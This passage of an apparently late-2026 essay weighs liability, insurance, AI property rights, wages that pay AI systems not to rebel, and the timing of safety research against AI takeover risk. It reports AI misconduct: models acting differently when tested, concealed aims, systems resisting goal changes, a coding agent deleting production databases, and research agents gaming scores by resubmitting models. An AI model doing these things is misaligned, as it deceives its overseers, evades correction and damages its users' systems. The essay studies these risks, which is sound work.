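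Insurance fills some of this gap, but it works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without claims cover the few who have them. AI losses may not be independent, because thousands of businesses now rely on a handful of models. *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but fears a failure in a popular model that produces thousands of claims at once. A government can cover larger losses than a private insurer because it can tax and borrow, but Trout accepts that it couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either. For that risk, his fee is effectively a tax on dangerous training, which can still deter developers because they pay it before any catastrophe.

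Insurers also have no history of AI takeovers from which to calculate a premium. They could study how a disaster might happen, as nuclear insurers did, and many who sell AI policies already run simulations to see how often a model makes mistakes. But a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would mislead insurers as well as regulators. Even a long record of claims could be misleading. Weil and colleagues expect harms from incompetence to become rarer as systems improve, while harms from misalignment may grow. An insurer whose ordinary claims were falling might therefore cut its premiums while the larger danger was increasing.

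Developers could also respond to heavy penalties by preventing near misses without reducing the chance of a takeover. A company might train a system not to commit small thefts but leave its underlying aims unchanged. The company might also conceal incidents or stop looking for them. Courts could weaken the incentive to prevent only small harms by reserving the largest penalties for cases where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Legal duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers would make concealment harder. Large awards also give victims and their lawyers a reason to investigate and sue, but only when an incident harms someone outside the company.

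Some dangers may produce no near misses. A patient system that behaves well until it is sure to win would cause no suspicious thefts or lawsuits beforehand. Hanson, however, expects many failed attempts for every success, and the careless agents of 2026 are limited evidence for his view. Weil admits his plan works badly if developers and their insurers expect few warning incidents, though he sees no strong reason to think they will.

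Penalties for near misses therefore fail in much the same cases as waiting, because both depend on early signs of danger. In the two-period model, these penalties are useful when q, the chance of timely warning, is fairly high, since they give developers a reason to heed the warnings. When q is low, a fee charged before training works better, if someone can estimate the risk.

### What insurers cover

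In 2025 and 2026, many insurers prepared to stop covering AI under ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. WR Berkley went further and proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

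These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and the lawsuits behind them have little to do with takeover. *The coverage gap* describes a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary invented a state lawsuit against it. The exclusions show that insurers find AI risks hard to price, but they don't show that insurers expect AI to seize power.

Insurers that cover cyberattacks have instead added AI to their policies, though often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) says that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases in nine seconds. Many cyber policies pay only for break-ins, and this was not one because the agent had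 valid credentials. Insurance is less likely to cover what a company's agents do when the company gives them more freedom.

New policies written for AI also leave gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering using investors' money for the rest. A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re offered at most $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars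 of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it doubted any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The market for AI insurance may grow. Insurers also struggled to price cyberattacks in the 2010s. According to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), they suffered massive losses before they raised premiums, narrowed their policies and built better models of the risk. They could learn from these losses because the attacks were numerous and the industry survived them. Insurers may learn to price ordinary AI failures the same way, but they can't learn to price an AI takeover from repeated losses.

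Nuclear insurance also began with exclusions. Ordinary American policies exclude nuclear accidents, and the coverage that American Nuclear Insurers sells to operators closely matches what those policies exclude. The industry thus moved the risk to a pool with its own experts and inspectors. AI insurers have written the exclusions but have not built a comparable pool.

### The law in late 2026

Americans harmed by AI can sue its developers under existing law, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as one of the main ways to get redress while federal legislation is slow. Several proposals would make such suits easier. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems and let officials and private citizens sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill includes claims for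 negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

The summer's incidents added momentum to the push for AI liability. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026) reports that in late September, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they are preparing more liability legislation.

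The proposal closest to Hanson's in its treatment of fault is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from modified versions. The bill addresses the difficulty of proving a defect, but strict liability deters little if the catastrophe destroys the company or the courts.

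Congress has not required frontier developers to insure against such harm. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July, and it would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) does not list compulsory insurance among the Act's main duties, and *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) does not list it among those in Anthropic's own draft. In the European Union, a revised directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, from December 2026. Victims still have to show that a product was defective, and the directive does not require developers to buy insurance.

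### What has to exist before the harm

Liability changes behaviour only if companies expect it when they make their decisions. A law passed after a near miss might punish the next one, but it would come too late to make anyone more careful about the first. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act about three months before America's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began producing power. Weil likewise wants legislatures to act early, because courts would take too long to establish new rules case by case.

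A liability scheme therefore lets a society defer some decisions but not others. Legislators can wait to specify training methods or safe designs, and they can adjust M, F or a training fee as they learn more. But they have to decide in advance who pays, whether victims must prove fault and how developers show that they have the money. They also have to require developers to keep reliable logs, because without them a court applying Hanson's formula can't establish whether an AI deceived people, whether its values changed or how closely its owner watched it.

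The timing of an insurance requirement matters too. Weil would let a developer deploy a dangerous system only if it could buy enough insurance or show enough capital of its own. If a law required $10 billion of cover today, no developer could buy it, so smaller companies would have to stop while the richest continued on their own capital. Legislators could start with an amount that insurers can supply and raise it on a published schedule, perhaps with the government covering losses above a certain level. This would give insurers time to train inspectors and pool their money.

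Hanson wanted a policy that costs little if the danger is small. The damages he proposed fit that aim reasonably well, because a company whose systems never deceive or steal will rarely pay them. Compulsory insurance is less certain to fit it. Insurers charge extra for risks they do not understand, so premiums could stay high for years even if a takeover is very unlikely. Some of that money would pay for research into how likely a takeover is, and people who want to wait need that research too.

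## Contracts with agents, human and artificial

Liability acts on the companies that build AI systems. Hanson expects that many of the methods employers use to influence their workers will also keep AI systems in line.

### The principal-agent problem

Suppose a woman hires a manager to run her shop. She sees the sales but not how hard he works. If sales fall, she can't tell whether he neglected the shop or roadworks kept customers away. Economists call her the principal and him the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting him to serve her interests when she can't fully observe what he knows and does.

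The owner can pay her manager a share of the profits, though he will then want a higher average income to make up for bad years he can't control. She can also check the stock, threaten to dismiss him, or let other candidates compete for the job. None of these works perfectly, so the manager usually gets more than he would need to take the job. If an equally able person would do it for $50,000 and he gets pay, perks and idle hours worth $60,000, the extra $10,000 is an agency rent.

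Paying for results can backfire when the employer can measure only some of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of teachers who spend less time on creative problem-solving when their pay depends on test scores. A garage that rewards mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary repairs. AI developers have the same problem with the rewards they use in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system went in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

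### Rents as a measure of control

In 2023 Hanson proposed using the rents that leaders extract as a rough measure of how badly people control their organisations. Heads of firms, charities and governments all take something at the expense of owners, customers or citizens. He thinks they take more in non-profits and publicly traded companies than in private firms, and more from people who are culturally distant from them, such as the poor. Competition keeps these rents tolerable. AI systems might be harder to control because humans would be slower and less competent than the systems, and more distant from them, but he argues that people could still prosper even if rents doubled or quadrupled.

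For example, suppose leaders now take 5% of an economy's output, and AI raises their share to 20% while output grows tenfold. Everyone else's income would still rise more than eightfold.

Hanson did not derive the factor of two or four from data, and rents may be the wrong thing to measure. A manager who takes nothing for years and then seizes the whole firm extracts no rent until the last day. Average rents could also stay low until a general failure if many ventures ran on systems with the same flaw.

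### The 2019 exchange with Christiano

Hanson set out the economics behind this view in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Paul Christiano's account of how people might gradually lose control. He reasoned that both the gains from using agents and the losses to them should grow roughly in proportion to how much people delegate. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would outgrow the gains until people were far worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this.

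Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily, but they have not found that intelligence is one of them. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and these agents still extract only modest rents. AI systems might be easier to manage than humans in some of these respects and harder in others. Copies of an AI are easy to replace, for example, but they may also coordinate easily.

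Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to run the kingdom, and he doubted that cleverer agents would leave the child worse off. Real child monarchs have had mixed results with their agents. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483, and his uncle and protector, Richard, took it within three months. Louis XIV became king of France at four. His chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, made one of the largest private fortunes in the country but left him a secure throne. Agency models measure losses like Mazarin's fortune, but not losses like Richard's seizure of the crown.

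Christiano replied that the child's real trouble starts when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers, because to keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose reasoning he can't follow. He added that the standard models assume a perfectly rational principal. A principal who can't follow an agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the agent's information, he argued, so a gap in intelligence should raise rents. Hanson answered that some models do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they do not show huge extra rents.

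The two men were partly arguing about different things. Christiano said he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents and gradually grow rich. People might then be better off in absolute terms but still lose their share of influence over the future. He thought Americans similarly are better off in absolute terms when China grows. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if they came into conflict with the AI systems they had enriched.

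### What the agency literature leaves out

Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined this dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, with help from several economists. They concluded that the literature is consistent with Christiano's scenario but provides little evidence about how likely it is. Agency models can estimate how much an agent earns from a task, but they don't cover whether it will later use the money to buy weapons.

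They also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two. Economists more often study the reverse case, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, described a principal who pays for a reduction in carbon dioxide and thinks only of carbon capture, while the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would reduce the gas but indirectly kill everyone. He said that economists seldom model such cases because the conclusion is so immediate, and that readers should not take the literature as ruling them out.

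Most agency models also assume that a court will enforce whatever the parties sign. Carlier and Davidson think this is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people. They add that people would promptly stop using AI systems that they could not hold to an agreement. A reader objected that this assumes people can learn by trial and error, which a sudden takeover or a long deception would prevent.

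Hanson replied that critics can call any theory's models limited and brittle, and that he had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different bear the burden of argument. He is right that a theory can be useful without being realistic in every detail. But these models leave out the possibility in dispute, an agent strong enough to overthrow the court. The literature is therefore decent evidence that clever AI staff would not ruin an ordinary business, but very little evidence for or against takeover.

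### Incomplete contracts

No contract covers everything, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, writing more terms costs money, and a court may be unable to check some of the facts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's training rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that developers should treat the gaps as routine rather than as occasional mistakes.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a robot with a human worker, both of whom have to carry boxes across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The robot knocks it over because its reward mentions only boxes. The worker's contract mentions only boxes too, but she walks around the vase. She knows that a court or an employer would read a duty of care into the agreement, and that she might lose pay, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase. She might also feel guilty.

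Language models have learned a great deal about such customs since 2018, and a robot that used a current model would probably recognise that it should spare the vase. But the worker not only knows what people expect but also has something to lose by ignoring it. Training on human writing supplies much of that knowledge, though it may give the robot little to lose.

Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Deferring decisions this way can be sensible, but the first contract sets the terms on which they bargain over the second. An employee with a five-year agreement, for example, can demand payment for giving it up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, more speculatively, that an AI able to resist changes to its goals might also have to be "bought out". Developers who plan to correct a system's aims later should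 therefore consider how strong its bargaining position will be by then.

Economists also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to make one's own choice happen. A board that relies only on figures from its AI system and approves whatever the system recommends still has formal authority but has lost most of its real authority.

### Rights to trade and own property

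In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law professor and a philosopher propose giving AI systems something to lose. They consider systems that can plan and act in the world, with goals somewhat different from ours. The owner of such a system has good reason to retrain or delete it, and the system has good reason to resist. The table shows the payoffs in their model.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
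|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't solve this, because a system that already expects to be deleted can't be threatened with anything worse.

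A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose humans attack only by exploiting AIs, and the law guarantees the AIs a minimum share. The AIs must get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to rebellion, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The AIs would also doubt the promise, because every concession leaves humans with less and a later government could withdraw it.

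A worse defect of a peace treaty is that if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time to use for its own purposes. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and each one leaves both parties better off.

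Over many years, the gains from trade could exceed anything a war would bring. In the table, a successful surprise attack is worth 2,000 more than peace. If future gains lose a tenth of their value with each year of delay, trade that brought each side about 200 a year indefinitely would cancel that advantage. Trade can thus remove greed as a motive for attack, but fear would remain a motive, because a side that expected to be attacked would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful.

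Trade with AIs also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they would. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself. But Salib and Goldstein concede that this fails if the scarce resource is one that people also need, such as energy. The AI would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Data centres already compete with households for electricity, so this exception may matter more than the general argument. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people would earn enough to buy food.

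The comparison with companies is imperfect as well. A company's directors are people who can go to prison, and a company cannot quickly make many copies of itself. The proposal addresses part of this difference by denying AI systems the rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. But someone would have to enforce those limits on systems that would gain a great deal by evading them.

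The proposal would also speed up the process that worried Christiano. AI systems that earn market prices, save and invest could come to own most of the world's capital without breaking a law. Hanson finds this prospect less alarming. In an earlier essay, he compared people in a world of vastly more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to, who care mainly that the locals respect property. He thought humans could live well on their savings if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people. This is a reason for hope, because AI systems that trade with one another will benefit from secure property rights, but it holds only if they can't easily exclude humans from those rights. Colonial courts, for example, often protected settlers' contracts with each other while the settlers took land from the people who already lived there.

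### Paying a system not to rebel

A more modest plan is to pay AI systems a wage, or a reward for admitting that they are misaligned. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, argues that these payments would be affordable if developers trained their systems to avoid gambles over money and other resources. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

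One way to describe this preference is that the system values money by its square root. The $40 is then worth about 6.3 to it. The gamble is worth half of 10, or 5, the same as a certain $25, so the system would choose any sure sum above $25 over the gamble. A risk-neutral system would value the gamble at its average payoff, $50, and turn down the $40.

The square root is not cautious enough to prevent a takeover. A system with an even chance of seizing the whole world's resources would still want more than a quarter of them to stay loyal, compared with more than half for a risk-neutral one. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends a formula under which the value of wealth levels off completely:

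u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money stops mattering to it. With α at 0.01, the first few hundred dollars are worth nearly as much to the system as any fortune. The smallest payment that would keep such a system from rebelling depends on two probabilities. The table assumes that a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance the system gives to being paid | Smallest payment that works |
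|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | $295 |
| 96% | 95% | No payment is enough |

As a continuing wage, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. Even a system with α 10,000 times smaller would need only about $1,000 a day, far less than the work of a very capable system would be worth. The price is therefore a minor problem. The main problem is that no offer is large enough unless the system thinks payment is more likely than victory.

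Nobody yet knows whether developers can train this preference reliably, and testing for it would also be hard. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that the system with the much smaller α is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000 but very cautious about enormous ones. A tester who offered small sums could not distinguish it from a system that would gamble on taking over the world, and nobody can honestly offer a gamble that large as a test.

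### Whether the promise can be believed

Developers control almost everything an AI system reads, and they constantly invent scenarios to test it. A system that has seen hundreds of fictional offers may reasonably assume that a real one is another test. It may also doubt that the company will still exist, or remember its promise, after AI has transformed the economy.

*Risk-Averse AIs* first proposes that developers actually pay AI systems what they promise. A developer could also reserve a channel in which it never makes a false offer, record its promises in public documents that are hard to forge, and assign a team to keep them. A charitable trust could hold the money, with a legal duty to carry out the systems' reasonable requests. Small payments make the promises easier to believe, because a system can see that a company gains little by cheating it of a few dollars.

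People would also have to check that the system kept its side of the bargain. They can test a vaccine or verify a proof, but a plan for controlling future AI might look sound and contain a deliberate flaw. The paper suggests paying for such work years later, once people can judge it, or having a different AI look for flaws in it. Paying later costs more, about $633 instead of $394 for a five-year wait, and depends even more on trust.

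A developer could pay an AI system to disclose that its aims differ from the developer's. The system would then spend the money on those aims, which would show researchers what they were. If a well-behaved system took the money, it would probably spend it on something people value, so little would be lost. A confession would be valuable evidence, but a deceptive system could confess to a harmless aim and conceal a dangerous one. If no system confessed, developers would not know whether all of them were aligned or some did not believe the offer.

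Criminals or a hostile AI might also try to outbid the developer for a system's loyalty. According to the paper, a cautious system would probably trust a known employer more than a stranger. This again assumes that the employer has earned the system's trust.

### Why the offers cannot all wait

None of these arrangements could bind a system that was nearly certain to win. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges this and proposes making offers to earlier systems, which might reveal their flaws and help people align the stronger ones that follow. In the table, the bargain fails once the chance of successful rebellion exceeds the chance of payment. Rebellion becomes more likely to succeed as AI grows more capable, and only a history of kept promises is likely to raise the chance of payment.

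A developer that waited for clear evidence of danger before making its first offer would start with no record of paying AI wages. Hanson's advice to save resources for later is little help here, because money saved for future wages can't buy a long record of having paid them. Starting early would cost around 10 cents a day per running copy, so very little money would be wasted if the danger proved imaginary, and even people who think takeover very unlikely could support a trial.

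Salib and Goldstein want work on the legal foundations for AI rights to begin before such systems exist, and drafting and debating a law does take years. Granting full property rights now would be much harder to justify. People could hide assets behind AI systems they secretly controlled, and if a legislature later took the rights back, AI systems would learn that human promises do not last.

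## When safety research is worth most

A record of kept promises takes years to build, but societies can buy many other kinds of preparation later. They can usually start a safety study next year instead of this year, and earn interest on the money in the meantime. Research also places little burden on anyone except the people who fund it and do it, so most objections to premature rules don't apply to it. People still have to decide how much of their limited money and skilled labour to use now, and on what.

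### The case for saving

Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years. Later researchers would also know more about what they were studying. Hanson told AI Impacts that it was still unknown in 2019 how AI would be built, how it would fit into the economy and on what terms anyone would buy it.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses the word "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of knowing in advance which work will be useful. He imagines a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another danger was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord guesses that specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth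 as much as the same research done later.

Savings are useless, however, if the danger arrives before anyone spends them. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, and the danger arrives with probability h each year. A dollar saved for a year is then worth 1.05 × (1 − h) dollars on average, so saving is better than spending only if h is below about 4.8%. If researchers also achieve 10% more with each dollar every year, the limit rises to about 13%. The table shows what $100 saved for ten years would be worth, compared with spending it now.

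| Yearly chance that the work comes too late | Even odds of arrival within | Value of $100 saved, interest only | Value if research also improves by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | $133 | $345 |
| 5% | 14 years | $98 | $253 |
| 10% | 7 years | $57 | $147 |
| 20% | 3 years | $17 | $45 |

The last column roughly matches Ord's guess, because research that improves by 10% a year is worth ten times as much after 24 years. Someone who shares Hanson's estimate of at least a century should therefore save nearly all the money meant for narrow technical work, while someone who expects even odds within three years should save none of it. In practice, a funder would spend some now and save the rest, since the first projects it funds are usually better than the hundredth.

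### What Ord would do early

Ord argues that some kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen, so he does not conclude that people should wait. His first example is changing direction. If a movement is training specialists for the wrong danger, correcting the mistake this year prevents further years of misdirected training. Skills and efficient organisations are also worth building early because people can use them for longer.

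Recruitment can compound, and Ord thinks an hour spent early on persuading others to join the field could produce a hundred hours of work later. That would require the field to grow by about 20% a year for 25 years. At 10% a year, the hour would produce only eleven. Growth also slows once most of the people who are easy to interest have joined. Ord warns that a field that grows too fast may lose its original values, produce more noise or collapse.

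Hanson's year-1000 analogy is an objection to this kind of field-building. He and Ord agree that detailed plans go out of date, but they disagree about how much of a field would remain useful when its plans do. Ord argues that money, political influence and committed supporters keep their value because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer. His argument is more convincing for general skills than for narrow ones. A researcher who can test one kind of AI system can learn to test another, but a proof about a design that nobody builds has little use.

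Some research also has to happen in sequence. Researchers may need a reliable way to detect deception before they can tell whether a training method removes it, and hiring ten times as many people would not let them do both stages at once. Ord was less sure of this argument for starting early than of the others. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most, which would be a weak reason to start decades ahead.

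He recommended spending the next decade mainly on setting a direction, building skills and growing the movement, and leaving most technical work for later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether the danger was credible, attract academics or help keep the movement together. His advice relied on surveys whose median dates for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, then some 25 to 35 years away. That decade has passed, and even if those dates still hold, only 14 to 24 years remain. The same reasoning therefore supports much more technical work in 2026 than it did in 2014.

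### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord mostly reasoned from a typical arrival date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered what to do about the chance that AI arrives much sooner. If it arrives in ten years, only people working now can prepare for it, whereas many more will have time to help if it takes 50. Extra work should therefore achieve more in the early case, because fewer people will contribute.

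His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and multiplied three ratios to find the relative value of work on the early case:

relative probability of the early case × relative usefulness of today's work on it × how many times more work the later case will eventually receive

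The median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By that estimate, work on the early case was worth about three times as much, although the early case was much less likely.

Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, that all work attracts further work in proportion. The value of more work on each case then depends on how much that case has already received. His colleagues' median guess was that the later case had received three times as much, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, making work on the later case worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. The guesses varied so much that, in the first model, the ratio is 0.12 with the lowest guess for every input and 153 with the highest. He concluded only that both cases deserved attention and that people might be neglecting the early one.

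He suggested that the neglect comes partly from a fear of looking foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, preparing for it will seem pointless afterwards 99 times out of 100, and few people want to spend 20 years on such work. He recognised, as Hanson does, that loud predictions of early arrival could make later warnings harder to believe, but he thought researchers could avoid seeming to make such predictions.

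Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. If the two periods now seemed equally likely, and nothing else had changed, his first model would give a ratio of 15 and his second a ratio of 3. But many safety researchers now study the systems that companies already sell, so the early case receives far more work than it did in 2015. The neglected case today may be a slower transition with a different kind of system. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to fix a date, and that people should plan their work together as a portfolio that accounts for this uncertainty.

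### A model of how fast to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer try to calculate how much to spend each year on making artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, safe. They imagine one funder who controls all the AI safety money in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers. Each year the funder divides this money between research, influence over how AI is developed, and savings. Research and influence make the world better prepared for AGI. As preparation increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off.

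| Input | Main value |
|---|---|
| Median arrival of AGI | 2040 |
| Money available | $4 billion |
| Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% |
| Yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes | 2% |
| Effect of doubling research spending | Research grows 23% faster |
| Effect of doubling spending on influence | Influence grows 15% faster |
| Time for influence to lose half its value | 2.8 years |

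Cook and Corlouer used a model to find the spending schedule with the best chance of success across all possible arrival dates. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases 35%. They estimated that funders actually spend no more than 3%.

The best spending rate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If the problem is of medium difficulty, the best average rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 30% a year with a median arrival date of 2030, 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050. If the problem is harder, the best rate is even higher when AGI is near, but lower when it is distant, because the funder has time to save enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Timing also matters more when AGI is near. At medium difficulty, the best schedule beats a constant 4% a year by 39% with a 2030 median, but by only 12% with a 2050 median.

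In the model, a clear advance warning that let the funder spend a tenth of its money in the last six months raised the measure of success by 36%. It also made faster spending before the warning slightly better, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected. Hanson's supporters might expect such a warning to strengthen the case for saving, but the result suggests that early spending and emergency spending can support each other, at least with their inputs.

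Those inputs are rough. The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook admitted that he had sometimes thought about one for only five minutes. A reader commenting on the forum page for *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought the 2% discount was far too high for dangers other than AI. The reader was also surprised that spending peaked after the most likely arrival date, and asked whether this was reason to reject the model.

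Another input, the 20% growth rate, came from an estimate that the movement's money had risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. More than half of the later figure was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared. Without his fortune, growth had been about 6% a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, but that rate is still higher than actual spending. The collapse also shows that a fund can lose its savings long before AI arrives, a risk that interest calculations usually leave out.

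Forecast dates have also moved closer. The 2040 median came from the forecasting site Metaculus, where by July 2026 the median for the first general AI system was October 2032. The expected wait has shrunk from 18 years to about six, so the model's 2030 case is now the nearest match. Cook assumed that research loses about 3% of its value each year, so it would keep 84% over six years but only 58% over 18. The shorter wait and the smaller loss of value both favour faster spending, and even a 2050 median implied spending 5% to 15% a year.

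However, the old percentages don't apply directly to today's funds. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how poorly it handled research the funder does not pay for, and AI companies now do a lot of safety research. If others would solve the problem anyway, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also lacks a detailed account of AI systems that do research, and those systems may now be the best reason to save.

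### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems will soon do safety research for a fraction of the present cost, a funder could get far more from its money by waiting. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. In a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith proposes that developers build systems that do it at least as well as top human experts, and then use them to help make more powerful systems safe. He points out that building such a system should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and that its help would speed up the rest of the work.

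Anthropic has tested a limited version of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten common faults in small language models. The faults included deception, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and looked at its scores, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

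The study scores each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closes. Raising a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, closes 75% of the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

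Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training, while each human earned $150.

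The comparison favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans could not see how their ideas performed and revise them. On three of the seven faults, no human idea made the model safer without damaging its other abilities. Some of the researchers could probably have fixed this problem on a second try. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that humans choose the tests and refine the promising methods that agents find.

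In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind, since a weaker system was helping to correct a stronger one.

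All of this depended on people already knowing how to measure the faults. The study did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and the methods may have harmed untested abilities. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

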